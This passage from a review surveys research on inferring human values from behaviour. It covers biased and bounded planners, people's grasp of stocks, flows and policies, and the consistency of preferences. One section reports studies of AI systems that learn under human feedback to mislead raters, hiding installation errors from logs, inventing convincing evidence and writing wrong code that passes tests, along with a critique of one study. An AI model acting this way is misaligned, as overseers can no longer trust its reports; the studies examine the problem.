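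In the most striking case, the same person eats at the donut shop twice and at the vegetarian café once over three episodes. An observer using a model without time inconsistency would conclude that she prefers donuts and treat the café visit as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 (plus or minus 0.05) that she prefers the café, because her one visit there followed a detour that makes sense as a way to avoid temptation. The probability is higher if the observer initially thinks very noisy behaviour is unlikely. However, the observer should hardly act on a probability of 0.59, which is close to even odds.

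Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of human judges.

- In the first experiment, 120 people saw a walk like Alice's or Beth's after two earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the café. They rated four explanations, and rated giving in to temptation (for Alice) and avoiding it (for Beth) above a wish for variety or a simple preference.
- In the second, 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, with no earlier episodes to go on. People and the algorithm agreed on the three leading kinds of explanation for each walk. Both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation.
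- In the third, 50 people saw the three episodes with two donut meals, and 54% inferred a preference for the café. The reported margin of 7 points includes an even split.

The experiments support the claim that people explain choices by temptation and ignorance as well as by preference. They do not show that such explanations are correct, because Alice and Beth are fictional and have no actual values to check against. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

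The method also requires the designer to know in advance which biases to include. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. A system that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

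### A mistaken picture of how the world responds

People sometimes make errors because they are wrong about what their actions will do. A driver who skids on ice, for example, may have steered correctly for a dry road. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that people act almost optimally according to their own internal model of how the world responds, and that this model may be false.

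Reddy and colleagues' method has two stages. A person first performs tasks whose rewards the designer already knows, and the algorithm searches for the internal model that makes her actions most probable, assuming she chooses noisily. It then keeps that internal model fixed and infers what she wants in new tasks. The first stage needs more than one task. If all the data come from someone steering towards a single target, the actions fit an internal model in which every action leads straight to that target. Using several targets rules this out, because the same internal model has to fit all the behaviour. The algorithm can also restrict its search to internal models in which each action has an effect that some action really has.

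In their simulations, a program moved around a grid of 49 squares with its controls scrambled, so that pressing "left" might move it down. The two-stage method recovered the rewards, but standard IRL, which assumes that the person knows what the buttons do, did not. An alternative that tried to learn the rewards and the internal model together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, so the tasks with known rewards matter a great deal.

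Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. They crashed often and played as though gravity were weaker than it was. In the internal model that best fit their play, the game ran more slowly than the real one. Reddy and colleagues used this model to build an assistant. It calculated where the player expected each button press to take the craft and chose the action that would bring it closest to that point. With the assistant, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

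This experiment involved real people but did not test value inference, because everyone was trying to land between the flags and Reddy and colleagues inferred rewards only from simulated users. The better play also does not prove that the players believed the game was slow. Someone who understands the physics but reacts too slowly would press the same buttons, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people who know how a system works may plan with a simplified version because the real one is too hard to think through. The difference hardly matters for the assistant, but a system that tried to correct a player's beliefs would not help her if she already knew the physics and could not keep up.

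The method also treats the internal model as fixed, although people learn as they practise. The models it worked with were very small, with far fewer parts than people's mistaken ideas about an economy or a climate. For Lunar Lander, the algorithm chose among 100 random settings of seven physical parameters, and only the speed of the game made much difference.

### Plans that stop early

Even someone with accurate beliefs cannot think through every consequence. In one maze from *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020), a player who wants a blue gem uses her only key on the first door in her way. This brings her closer to the gem, but a second door still blocks her way, and she can no longer reach the gem because she didn't collect two more keys first. An observer can still tell that she wanted the blue gem, because she walked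 past the door to the red gem and opened the one that led towards the blue.

Tan and colleagues model the player as someone who searches for a plan until she has considered a limited number of positions. She then carries out the most promising partial plan, and searches again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. The search limit varies at random, and very short and very long searches are both unlikely. The observer keeps a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. As the player moves, the observer extends these guesses and gives less weight to those that don't match her moves. Unlike most IRL methods, this one doesn't require the observer to compute the perfect route to every goal in advance, which is impossible in large problems.

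Putting the randomness in the planning also changes what can be inferred from behaviour. Under noisy choice, each step can go wrong independently, so a player who turns back may have made several mistakes in a row, whereas under the planning model she is following a new plan. Turning back for a second key is then strong evidence that she wants what it unlocks. In one maze, a player turned back for a second key on her way to the blue gem. Tan and colleagues' algorithm switched its inference to the blue gem, as human judges did, while a noisy-choice version of Bayesian IRL still gave the yellow gem a high probability.

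Over ten such walks, the algorithm's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the average judgement of eight people, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. Tan and colleagues also recorded five people pursuing assigned goals, 30 attempts each. Three quarters of the way through an attempt, the algorithm ranked the true goal first 79% of the time with three gems to choose from (chance would be 33%), and 73% of the time in a game of stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words (chance would be 20%). This is a more direct test than agreement with onlookers, because the true goals were known, but the sample was very small. The algorithm also had the complete list of possible goals. Tan and colleagues note that the goals people pursue in life are unlimited, and that many are only steps towards other goals.

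How far ahead a person thinks can also be inferred. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) starts with a case that noisy choice cannot explain. Someone prefers an orange star to a blue one and takes it when both are easy to reach. When the orange star is just as close but the route is hard to find, she takes the blue one. The noisy-choice model predicts the same behaviour both times because the values and distances haven't changed, but her choices make sense if she can plan only a few moves ahead.

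Jacob and colleagues give each person, or each group of similar people, a distribution over budgets, where a budget is the number of steps for which she runs a planning procedure. The probability of an action is then

P(a) = Σ P(b) × P(a | R, b)

where the sum runs over the possible budgets b, and R is the reward function. Computing this looks expensive, since it requires a separate prediction for every budget. But many planning procedures improve an answer step by step and can stop at any time. Running such a procedure for 20 steps produces the answers for all the shorter budgets along the way, at no extra cost.

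They first generated maze data from five simulated players with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. Their method predicted 44% of the players' moves exactly, compared with 20% for the noisy-choice model, and recovered the budgets almost perfectly. The simulated players followed the same model that the method assumes, so this shows only that the calculation works.

The budget model's advantage nearly disappeared with human data. The data came from 46,994 rounds of a game in which a speaker described one of three colours and a listener had to pick it out. A speaker who thinks about the listener may call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is also purple. The budget was the number of steps of such reasoning. When Jacob and colleagues grouped players by skill, the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time and a noisy-choice version 83.9%. When they grouped games by difficulty,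 the budget model did worse, with 82.7% against 83.5%. A model with no such reasoning scored 83.3%.

In chess, the budget was the number of positions a player examined before moving. With players grouped by rating, the method predicted 44.2% of moves. An established model that varies how much players trust their search over their habits predicted 43.8%, and a model that only imitates typical moves predicted 42.1%.

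The inferred budgets are more impressive than these predictions. They rose with a chess player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. In the colour game, the weakest pairs of players appeared not to reason about the listener, while stronger pairs sometimes did. The budgets therefore measure something real about how people think. But the chess study assumed that everyone wanted to win and fitted a single estimate of how good each position is to all players, so it could not show whether knowing a person's budget helps to infer what she values.

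### Simplified pictures of a problem

A limit on planning captures the fact that people stop thinking at some point, but not what they leave out. Resource rationality, an approach that Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, treats people as making the best use of limited time, memory and attention. On this view, a shortcut is reasonable if it saves enough effort to make up for the mistakes it causes. In 2022, Mark Ho and colleagues applied the idea to how people represent a problem before they plan. They proposed that people form a simplified picture, or construal, which keeps the details most important to the plan and leaves out others to save attention.

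A person's construal of a situation can mislead an observer in much the same way as options the person never considered. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who would much rather have coffee at a local bakery than at a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can be reached only through an unlocked building. She has not noticed this way in, so she buys her coffee at the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she sees the city as it is concludes that she prefers the fast-food restaurant.

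Their remedy is to infer the reward function and the construal together. The calculation resembles that of Reddy and colleagues, with an imagined set of rules in place of the real one, but without a first stage of tasks with known rewards. Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much reward a learner can lose by ignoring construals:

loss ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × (largest mismatch between the real and imagined rules)

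R_max is the largest reward and γ is the exponential discount factor, which is close to 1 when the distant future matters. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the first part of the formula from 90 × R_max to 9,900 × R_max. Ignoring a construal can therefore cause a far larger loss in long-term planning than in short tasks, though the formula gives the worst-case loss, not a typical one.

Rane and colleagues tested the method in three mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some obstacles had light-coloured notches that a walker could pass through. In the hardest scenario, a simulated walker preferred pink but did not know about the notches, so she reached pink in one maze and settled for yellow in the other two. An algorithm that inferred only rewards inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred that she preferred pink.

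One hundred people then judged the same walks, and 70% of them gave the right answer in the hardest scenario, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the rewards-only method, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The judges also knew from the instructions that walkers might overlook the notches and that a goal might then seem out of reach. The study therefore shows that people can use this explanation when they are told about it, but not that they would think of it unprompted.

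The algorithm had the same help, since its designers had specified that the notches were the one thing a walker might miss. In the paper's 2023 version, Rane and colleagues accept that such a hard-coded list would clearly be insufficient in the real world, where people may overlook countless features. They mention people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible. A system that hadn't considered this gap in their knowledge would conclude that they don't want the money.

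### Learning the human model from data

Since nobody can list every bias in advance, an alternative is to learn the human model. Shah and colleagues tried this with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Once the network imitates how a person plans, the learner can keep the network fixed and adjust the reward function until its policy matches what the person did.

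Behavioural data alone cannot determine both a person's rewards and how she plans. For example, someone who perfectly maximises a reward function behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises its negative. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that the person plans in the same way in all similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. One version assumes that her rewards are known in some tasks, and trains the network on those tasks first. The other assumes that she is close to optimal, so it trains the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusts the network and the estimated rewards together.

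They tested both versions on 12 simulated people in grid mazes, including naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, and planners who were too confident or not confident enough about where their moves would take them. They scored each version by the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum.

| Human model in the network | Average score |
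|---|---|
| Learned, with rewards known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned, assuming near-optimal behaviour | 86.4% |
| Fixed as noisy choice | 79.7% |
| Fixed as optimal | 67.0% |

Learning the human model thus worked better than assuming a wrong one. But a network only approximates planning, and in many cases the resulting loss was larger than the gain from learning. When the person was a perfect planner, the learned models scored 87% to 89%, while an exact planning calculation that assumed optimal behaviour scored 98.1%. The exact calculation also scored over 96% for both kinds of hyperbolic discounter, although it wrongly assumed they were optimal. It failed badly with some noisy planners, scoring 8.7% for one whose only flaw was noise. Shah and colleagues conclude that designers need something between a fixed theory of human error and a purely learned one.

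Their results also show that choosing a human model by how well it predicts behaviour can mean choosing one that learns almost nothing about values. Without initial training to imitate a perfect planner, the network that learned everything together predicted 72.4% of a perfect planner's moves in new mazes, more than any other method. Yet acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact calculation predicted only 25.7% of the moves, partly because several moves are often equally good, but acting on its inferred rewards earned 98.1% of the maximum.

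All of these people were simulated, but psychologists have since trained models on large collections of real choices. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published a study of people's choices between two gambles in about 10,000 problems. They used neural networks to search for the theory that best predicted the choices, and found that predictions improved when the value of one gamble could depend on the other gamble. A single fixed number for each gamble cannot represent this dependence. Studies like this can supply a well-tested model of how people choose between gambles, where researchers can assume that more money is better. They are less helpful when researchers don't already know what people value.

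In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama that they fine-tuned on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. It predicted the choices of new participants better than established psychological models in nearly all the experiments. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that good predictions do not make Centaur a model of how people think. They reported that it could recall strings of up to 256 digits, while people can recall about seven.

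Centaur is also hard to use for value learning because it predicts choices directly from the text of an experiment, with no separate input for a reward function. A learner therefore cannot use the method of Shah and colleagues, who kept their network model of the human fixed and solved for the person's values.

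## How well people understand complex systems

The woman who walks to a closed café has one fact wrong and finds out when she gets there. When people choose between tax policies or judge the work of an AI system, the outcome depends on many parts that affect one another, often with long delays. Psychologists have studied how well people understand such systems and whether they notice when they don't.

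### Confidence and explanation

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to think we understand how things work in more detail than we do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that their participants learned to use a seven-point scale and rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings were lower after they had tried to explain.

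The first study had only 16 participants, all Yale students, but researchers have since found the illusion in experts and children too. Mills and Keil (2004) tested 48 children in each of three school grades, and the second and fourth graders clearly overestimated how well they understood mechanical devices.

The illusion is weaker for facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Someone who pairs a phone with a speaker every day may know nothing about short-range radio. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining one thing also exposes the illusion for unrelated things. Ratings may therefore fall partly because people become less confident in general, rather than because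 they discover a particular gap.

Philip Fernbach and colleagues applied the method to politics in 2013. In their first experiment, about 200 Americans recruited online gave their positions on policies such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After explaining step by step how a policy would work, they rated their understanding lower and took less extreme positions. In a second experiment, people who instead listed reasons for their position did not become more moderate.

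The finding about moderation has not replicated. In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published three preregistered replications, with about 1,000 participants in total. Explaining a policy again lowered people's ratings of their understanding, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. People can apparently discover that they don't know how a policy works and still support it just as strongly. Their support may rest on something other than the policy's expected effects, such as trust in the party that proposed it.

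### Stocks and flows

A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down over time, such as the water in a bathtub, and its flows are what enters and leaves it. The stock rises whenever the inflow is larger than the outflow, even if the inflow is shrinking. Linda Booth Sweeney and John Sterman gave graduate students at MIT graphs of the water entering and leaving a bathtub and asked them to sketch the amount of water in it. Only 36% got it right, according to *Building Blocks of Dynamic Systems*.

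Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, tried to find out why. In their main task, participants see how many people enter and leave a department store each minute, and have to say when the most people entered, when the most left, and when the store was fullest and emptiest. In a simplified version, the net inflow is largest in the second minute, when 10 people enter and 5 leave. But more people enter than leave until the sixth minute, so the store is fullest then, with 12 more people than at the start. After the seventh minute more people leave than enter, and the store ends with 12 fewer people than at the start.

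The percentages below are correct answers.

| Version of the task | People | Most entering | Most leaving | Fullest | Emptiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-minute graph, mostly MIT graduate students | 173 | 96% | 95% | 44% | 31% |
| 12 minutes, as a graph, table or text | 264 | 89% | 83% | 56% | 46% |
| Store, bathtub or two moving cars | 47 | 96% | 94% | 28% | 26% |
| Free to leave early once correct (first attempt) | 32 | 94% | 97% | 16% | 13% |

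Almost everyone could read the data. In the first group, 29% thought the store was fullest when net inflow peaked, and 17% thought the answer could not be worked out. Cronin and colleagues conclude that many people expect a stock to follow the same pattern as its flows. Fewer data points, familiar settings and a reason to try hard did not significantly improve the answers, although the bathtub group had only 13 people.

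*Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* objects that the way researchers present the problem may hide what people understand. Someone may know that a bathtub fills when the tap runs faster than the drain, yet fail to apply this to two jagged lines on a graph. However, *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* reproduced the failure with 400 participants, and people who follow a debate about public debt or carbon emissions often have to work from similar graphs.

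### Exponential growth and simulated towns

People also underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years, and asked what it would be five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Most people guessed less than a tenth of that. The same error leads savers to underestimate compound interest.

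The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied how people manage whole systems. In one of his simulations, 12 people had complete control of Tanaland, an imaginary farming region in East Africa. Most began by improving medical care and the food supply. The population then grew faster than the harvests, and famine followed. In another simulation, 48 people each acted as mayor of Lohhausen, a simulated town with more than 2,000 connected variables, for ten simulated years over eight two-hour sessions. The better mayors asked more questions about causes and tested their guesses, while the worse ones switched from problem to problem.

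Dörner reported that intelligence tests did not predict who would succeed in his simulations, but a 2015 meta-analysis by Matthias Stadler and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.43 between intelligence and performance on complex problems. Dörner's participants had to learn an unfamiliar system in a few hours, without the staff and records that a real mayor has, so the simulations probably make people look less capable than they are in their own jobs.

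### Where people understand systems well

People do much better with familiar systems that give quick, clear feedback. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that it should be trusted only when the environment has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Weather forecasters meet both conditions, and they soon learn whether it rained. When American forecasters have given a 70% chance of rain, it has rained about 70% of the time. Political forecasters often wait years to learn whether they were right. In Philip Tetlock's study of 284 experts, published in 2005, simple statistical rules predicted political events better than the experts did.

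Feedback helps less when it only marks answers as wrong. Participants in the last group in the table could keep trying for up to an hour, and an experimenter marked their wrong answers after each attempt. The shares who correctly answered the two questions about the store's population reached 81% and 84% only after six attempts, and the rest never answered correctly.

People can also be right about a system in general and wrong about its workings. *The People versus Behavioral Science* found that ordinary people's views of why others obey rules largely matched the research at a general level. It warns that the match may be weaker in the details, as in physics, where people know about force and gravity but make mistakes when explaining how a ball moves through the air. A learner therefore has better grounds for inferring someone's values from her route to work than from her vote on a carbon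 tax, whose effects are harder to understand.

### From a misunderstood policy to a wrong value

Suppose a woman backs a policy that costs 3 because she thinks it has an 80% chance of a benefit worth 10 to her. She expects a benefit of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so her support makes sense. But the true chance is 20%, which makes the expected benefit only 2. If a learner uses the true chance and models her as knowing it, it will infer from her support that 0.2 × v is more than 3, where v is what the benefit is worth to her, so v is more than 15. If it uses the chance she believed instead, it will infer only that 0.8 × v is more than 3, so v is more than 3.75. Only the second inference is consistent with her actual value of 10.

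The noisy-choice model makes the error more precise but no smaller. In that model, how often she backs such a policy depends on its expected benefit minus its cost, which for her is 8 − 3 = 5. Even if the learner knows β, it must set v to 40 to get the same difference from a 20% chance. It would then pay up to 40 on her behalf to guarantee an outcome worth 10 to her.

The error can also go in the opposite direction. Someone who mistakes an 80% chance for a 20% chance will oppose the same policy, since she expects a benefit of 2 for a cost of 3. The learner then infers that the benefit is worth less than 3.75 to her.

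Preferences over policies differ from preferences over outcomes because they usually combine what people want with what they think the policy will do. A system that followed the woman's policy preference would adopt the policy and leave her worse off by 1 on average, while one that followed her preferences over outcomes would reject the policy even though she asked for it.

Misunderstanding accumulation can also lead people to support policies that won't achieve what they want. Cronin and colleagues point out that people were emitting greenhouse gases about twice as fast as natural processes removed them. The amount in the atmosphere would therefore keep rising, even if emissions fell, until the two rates matched. Most adults in earlier experiments thought the atmospheric amount would follow the same pattern as emissions. Someone who wants a stable climate may therefore support a policy that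 only slows the growth of emissions. A learner that assumes she understands accumulation will infer that she doesn't mind the warming.

Correcting a belief can change which policies people support. In 2020 Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans underestimated how fast coronavirus infections grew, and that correcting the error increased their support for social distancing. The simplest explanation is that they cared about infection as much as before but better understood what distancing would prevent.

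A learner can ask people what they expect a policy to do, or try to infer their false beliefs from their behaviour. But it can't assume that every policy preference is a means to an end. Some people oppose a tax because they think it is unfair, whatever its effects, and a learner that considered only outcomes would miss something they value.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

People who rate an AI system's work may see only some of what it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o) about the full sequence of events s. She then chooses noisily between observations according to the return she expects:

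G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′)

G(s′) is how good the sequence of events s′ really is by her own values, o(s) is what she sees when s happens, and the sum runs over every sequence that might have produced that observation. B corresponds to the 80% in the policy example. Standard RLHF assumes that she sees everything, so it learns G_obs instead of G and trains the system to do work that looks good to her.

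In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that installation succeeds half the time and success is worth 4. A failure with an error message is worth −2, a hidden failure is worth −3, and not trying is worth 0. When the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried. An empty log therefore seems to her to be worth 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6, which is better than the −2 for an error message. Training on her judgments teaches the assistant to hide errors, because doing so seems to be worth 1.7 on average. It is actually worth 0.5, while reporting errors openly is worth 1. She would prefer an error message to an empty log only if she thought the chance of a hidden failure was above two thirds.

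Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for cases where a system looks better to the rater than the best policy would, and she overestimates its work by more. They also describe overjustification, in which the system gives up real value so that the rater won't underestimate it. They compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that when RLHF selects a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, the suboptimal policy must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

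Knowing what the rater believes solves only part of the problem. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so a designer can learn from the rater's feedback only the average value of the two cases, weighted by her beliefs. A reward function that puts a huge value on success when the assistant was set to hide errors, and a low value on success when it wasn't, can fit her choices equally well. In four simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version that used the rater's beliefs found it in three, one of which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. A designer would also need to know these beliefs for every possible log, and Lang and colleagues note that people don't form beliefs about the entire state of a complex environment.

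### Evaluators who run out of time

Raters can also have all the material they need but too little time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, recruited 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, with a language model's argument to help them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

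| Task | Wrong judgements, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF raised people's approval rate for outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. On the reading task, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, readers judged only slightly better than chance before RLHF and, in one condition, worse than chance afterwards. The trained models invented more convincing evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the students' own tests despite being wrong.

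Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that ordinary RLHF caused this. They found that the training code cut each passage to a small fraction of its length. By GPT-4o's estimate, this removed the information needed to answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. They repeated the training for one of the three conditions, using full passages, a newer model and prompts that had the model reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline therefore also depended on the model or the prompts.

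In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues write that training software commonly shortens inputs. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to read a long text.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters. The original raters had the full passage, and their errors on the outputs they saw are still evidence of how much people miss in three minutes. The critique casts doubt on how often normal training produces such misleading outputs. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. They looked less closely at the programming task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if similar flaws explained most of the effect there.

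### Plans that the machine cannot carry out

A user can also be wrong about the machine. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes someone who asks a household robot for tea and suggests that it climb a ladder to get the good tea leaves from the cupboard. She doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. If it follows only her request for tea, it will use the poor leaves within its reach.

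Their method treats her plan as evidence of her goal. The robot works out what the kitchen would be like if the plan had gone as she imagined, with good tea in the cup and the ladder by the cupboard. Her real goal must include what she asked for, and anything else in it must be part of that imagined result. If the robot can produce that whole result its own way, it doesn't need to ask her anything. Otherwise it asks about one detail at a time, such as whether it has to use the ladder, starting with the questions that seem most useful for working out whether it can reach her goal. It doesn't ask whether tea is all she wants, because she would leave out things she takes for granted, such as that the tea should contain water.

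In the tea example, the robot asked 4.2 questions on average. Mechergui and Sreedharan also tried the method on 25 standard planning problems, 13 of which needed no questions. In problems about stacking blocks, the robot had to ask about almost every detail. The users in these tests were simulated and always answered correctly.

The method assumes that the robot knows exactly what the user believes about it, and that her plan would achieve her goal if those beliefs were true. A user who misjudges accumulation can violate the second assumption even when her beliefs about the robot are correct. For example, she might tell the robot to fill a bath halfway by turning the tap down, expecting the water level to fall with the flow. The robot would calculate that her plan makes the bath overflow.

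## How well people can rank options

Someone can have a clear ranking of outcomes and still support the wrong policy because they misjudge what it will do. To test whether people have such a ranking, researchers mostly use options that are easy to understand, such as simple gambles, wine or photographs of faces. Someone with a complete value function could rank any two of these options, without cycles, and would give the same order whenever and however they were asked.

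### Cycles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce cyclic preferences using five gambles. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00, and each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so that e offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small differences in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, choosing a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. He expected the same people to choose e over a, because the difference in chance between those two was too large to ignore.

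Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight produced cycles, five of which were statistically significant by Tversky's test. One student accurately described the rule afterwards but did not think it would lead to intransitive choices. Tversky did not claim that cycles are common. When he doubled the differences in probability between neighboring gambles, only 6 of 36 new students met the screening criterion, compared with 13 for the original gambles.

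Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if she chose it more than half the time. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) shows how this rule can make transitive preferences look cyclic. In its example, a professor always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she has just taught. From closest to farthest, the places are the alumni centre, library and coffee shop on Mondays; the library, coffee shop and alumni centre on Wednesdays; and the coffee shop, alumni centre and library on Fridays. Across the week, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three, so her majority choices form a cycle even though her ranking is transitive every day.

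If every choice comes from some transitive ranking, the proportions must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

for any three options. The professor just meets this limit, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Tversky's student exceeded it. She chose a over d 45% of the time, so for a, d and e the sum is 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. With only 20 choices per pair, however, chance alone could produce results like hers about a third of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues found that only one of Tversky's eight students broke the limits by more than chance would explain.

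They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using an updated version of Tversky's gambles and two other sets. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices broke the limits significantly, both from the same student. In simulations, the test detected 77% of 1,000 randomly chosen patterns that broke the limits.

This defence of transitivity drops the assumption that preferences are stable. The professor has three rankings, but a learner that gave each meeting place one fixed number would treat them as equally good to her. Regenwetter and colleagues also point out that experiments like Tversky's force people to choose, so the data look complete even if people's preferences are not.

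Choice proportions can also hide cycles. Someone who followed a cycle half the time and the reverse cycle the other half would choose each option in a pair 50% of the time and pass the test. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, therefore argues for examining whole patterns of answers within each round of questions. The replications disagree partly because they use different criteria. *Risky decision making* reports that several recent studies failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications and find many people whose majority choices form the cycles that a model of Tversky's predicts.

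Other gambles produce cycles more readily. Consider three lotteries that each pay one of three equally likely amounts: A pays $2, $4 or $9, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7. A has a 5/9 chance of paying more than B, B has a 5/9 chance of paying more than C, and C has a 5/9 chance of paying more than A. Anyone who chooses the lottery that is likelier to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries this way and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choice, even after they considered transitive explanations. Researchers have mostly found cycles by looking for options that cause them.

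### Choosing, pricing and wording

Changing how a question is asked reverses people's rankings much more easily. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared two kinds of bet. A typical safe bet gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. A typical long shot gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Their average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.86 and $3.85. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked students to choose between such bets and, separately, to name the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

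The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that preference reversals came from flaws in the experiments, such as students having no money at stake. In 1979 they listed 13 possible explanations and designed experiments to rule most of them out. With real payments, people who had chosen the safe bet still priced the long shot higher about 70% of the time. People who had chosen the long shot priced the safe bet higher about 13% of the time.

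In a preference reversal, a person chooses a safe bet over a long shot but puts a higher price on the long shot. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the possible causes and found that the main one was people overpricing the long shot. They attributed only about a tenth of reversals to intransitive preferences, though reversals look like cycles. Their explanation for the overpricing is that people focus more on the size of the prize when they name a price in dollars. A learner would therefore rank the long shot first if it inferred values from prices, but the safe bet first if it inferred them from choices.

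The wording of the options matters too. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain and the other as having a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain programme. When the same programmes were described by their deaths instead, with 400 people dying for certain or a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die, only 22% chose the certain one. A 2014 project repeated the experiment with 36 groups of participants and found the same effect at about half the original size.

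Some of this effect may come from how people understand the sentences. David Mandel suggested in 2014 that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two descriptions are not equivalent. In his experiments, the effect disappeared when the wording made clear that the number was exact. This explanation doesn't apply to preference reversals, since both tasks describe the bets identically.

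### Asking again later

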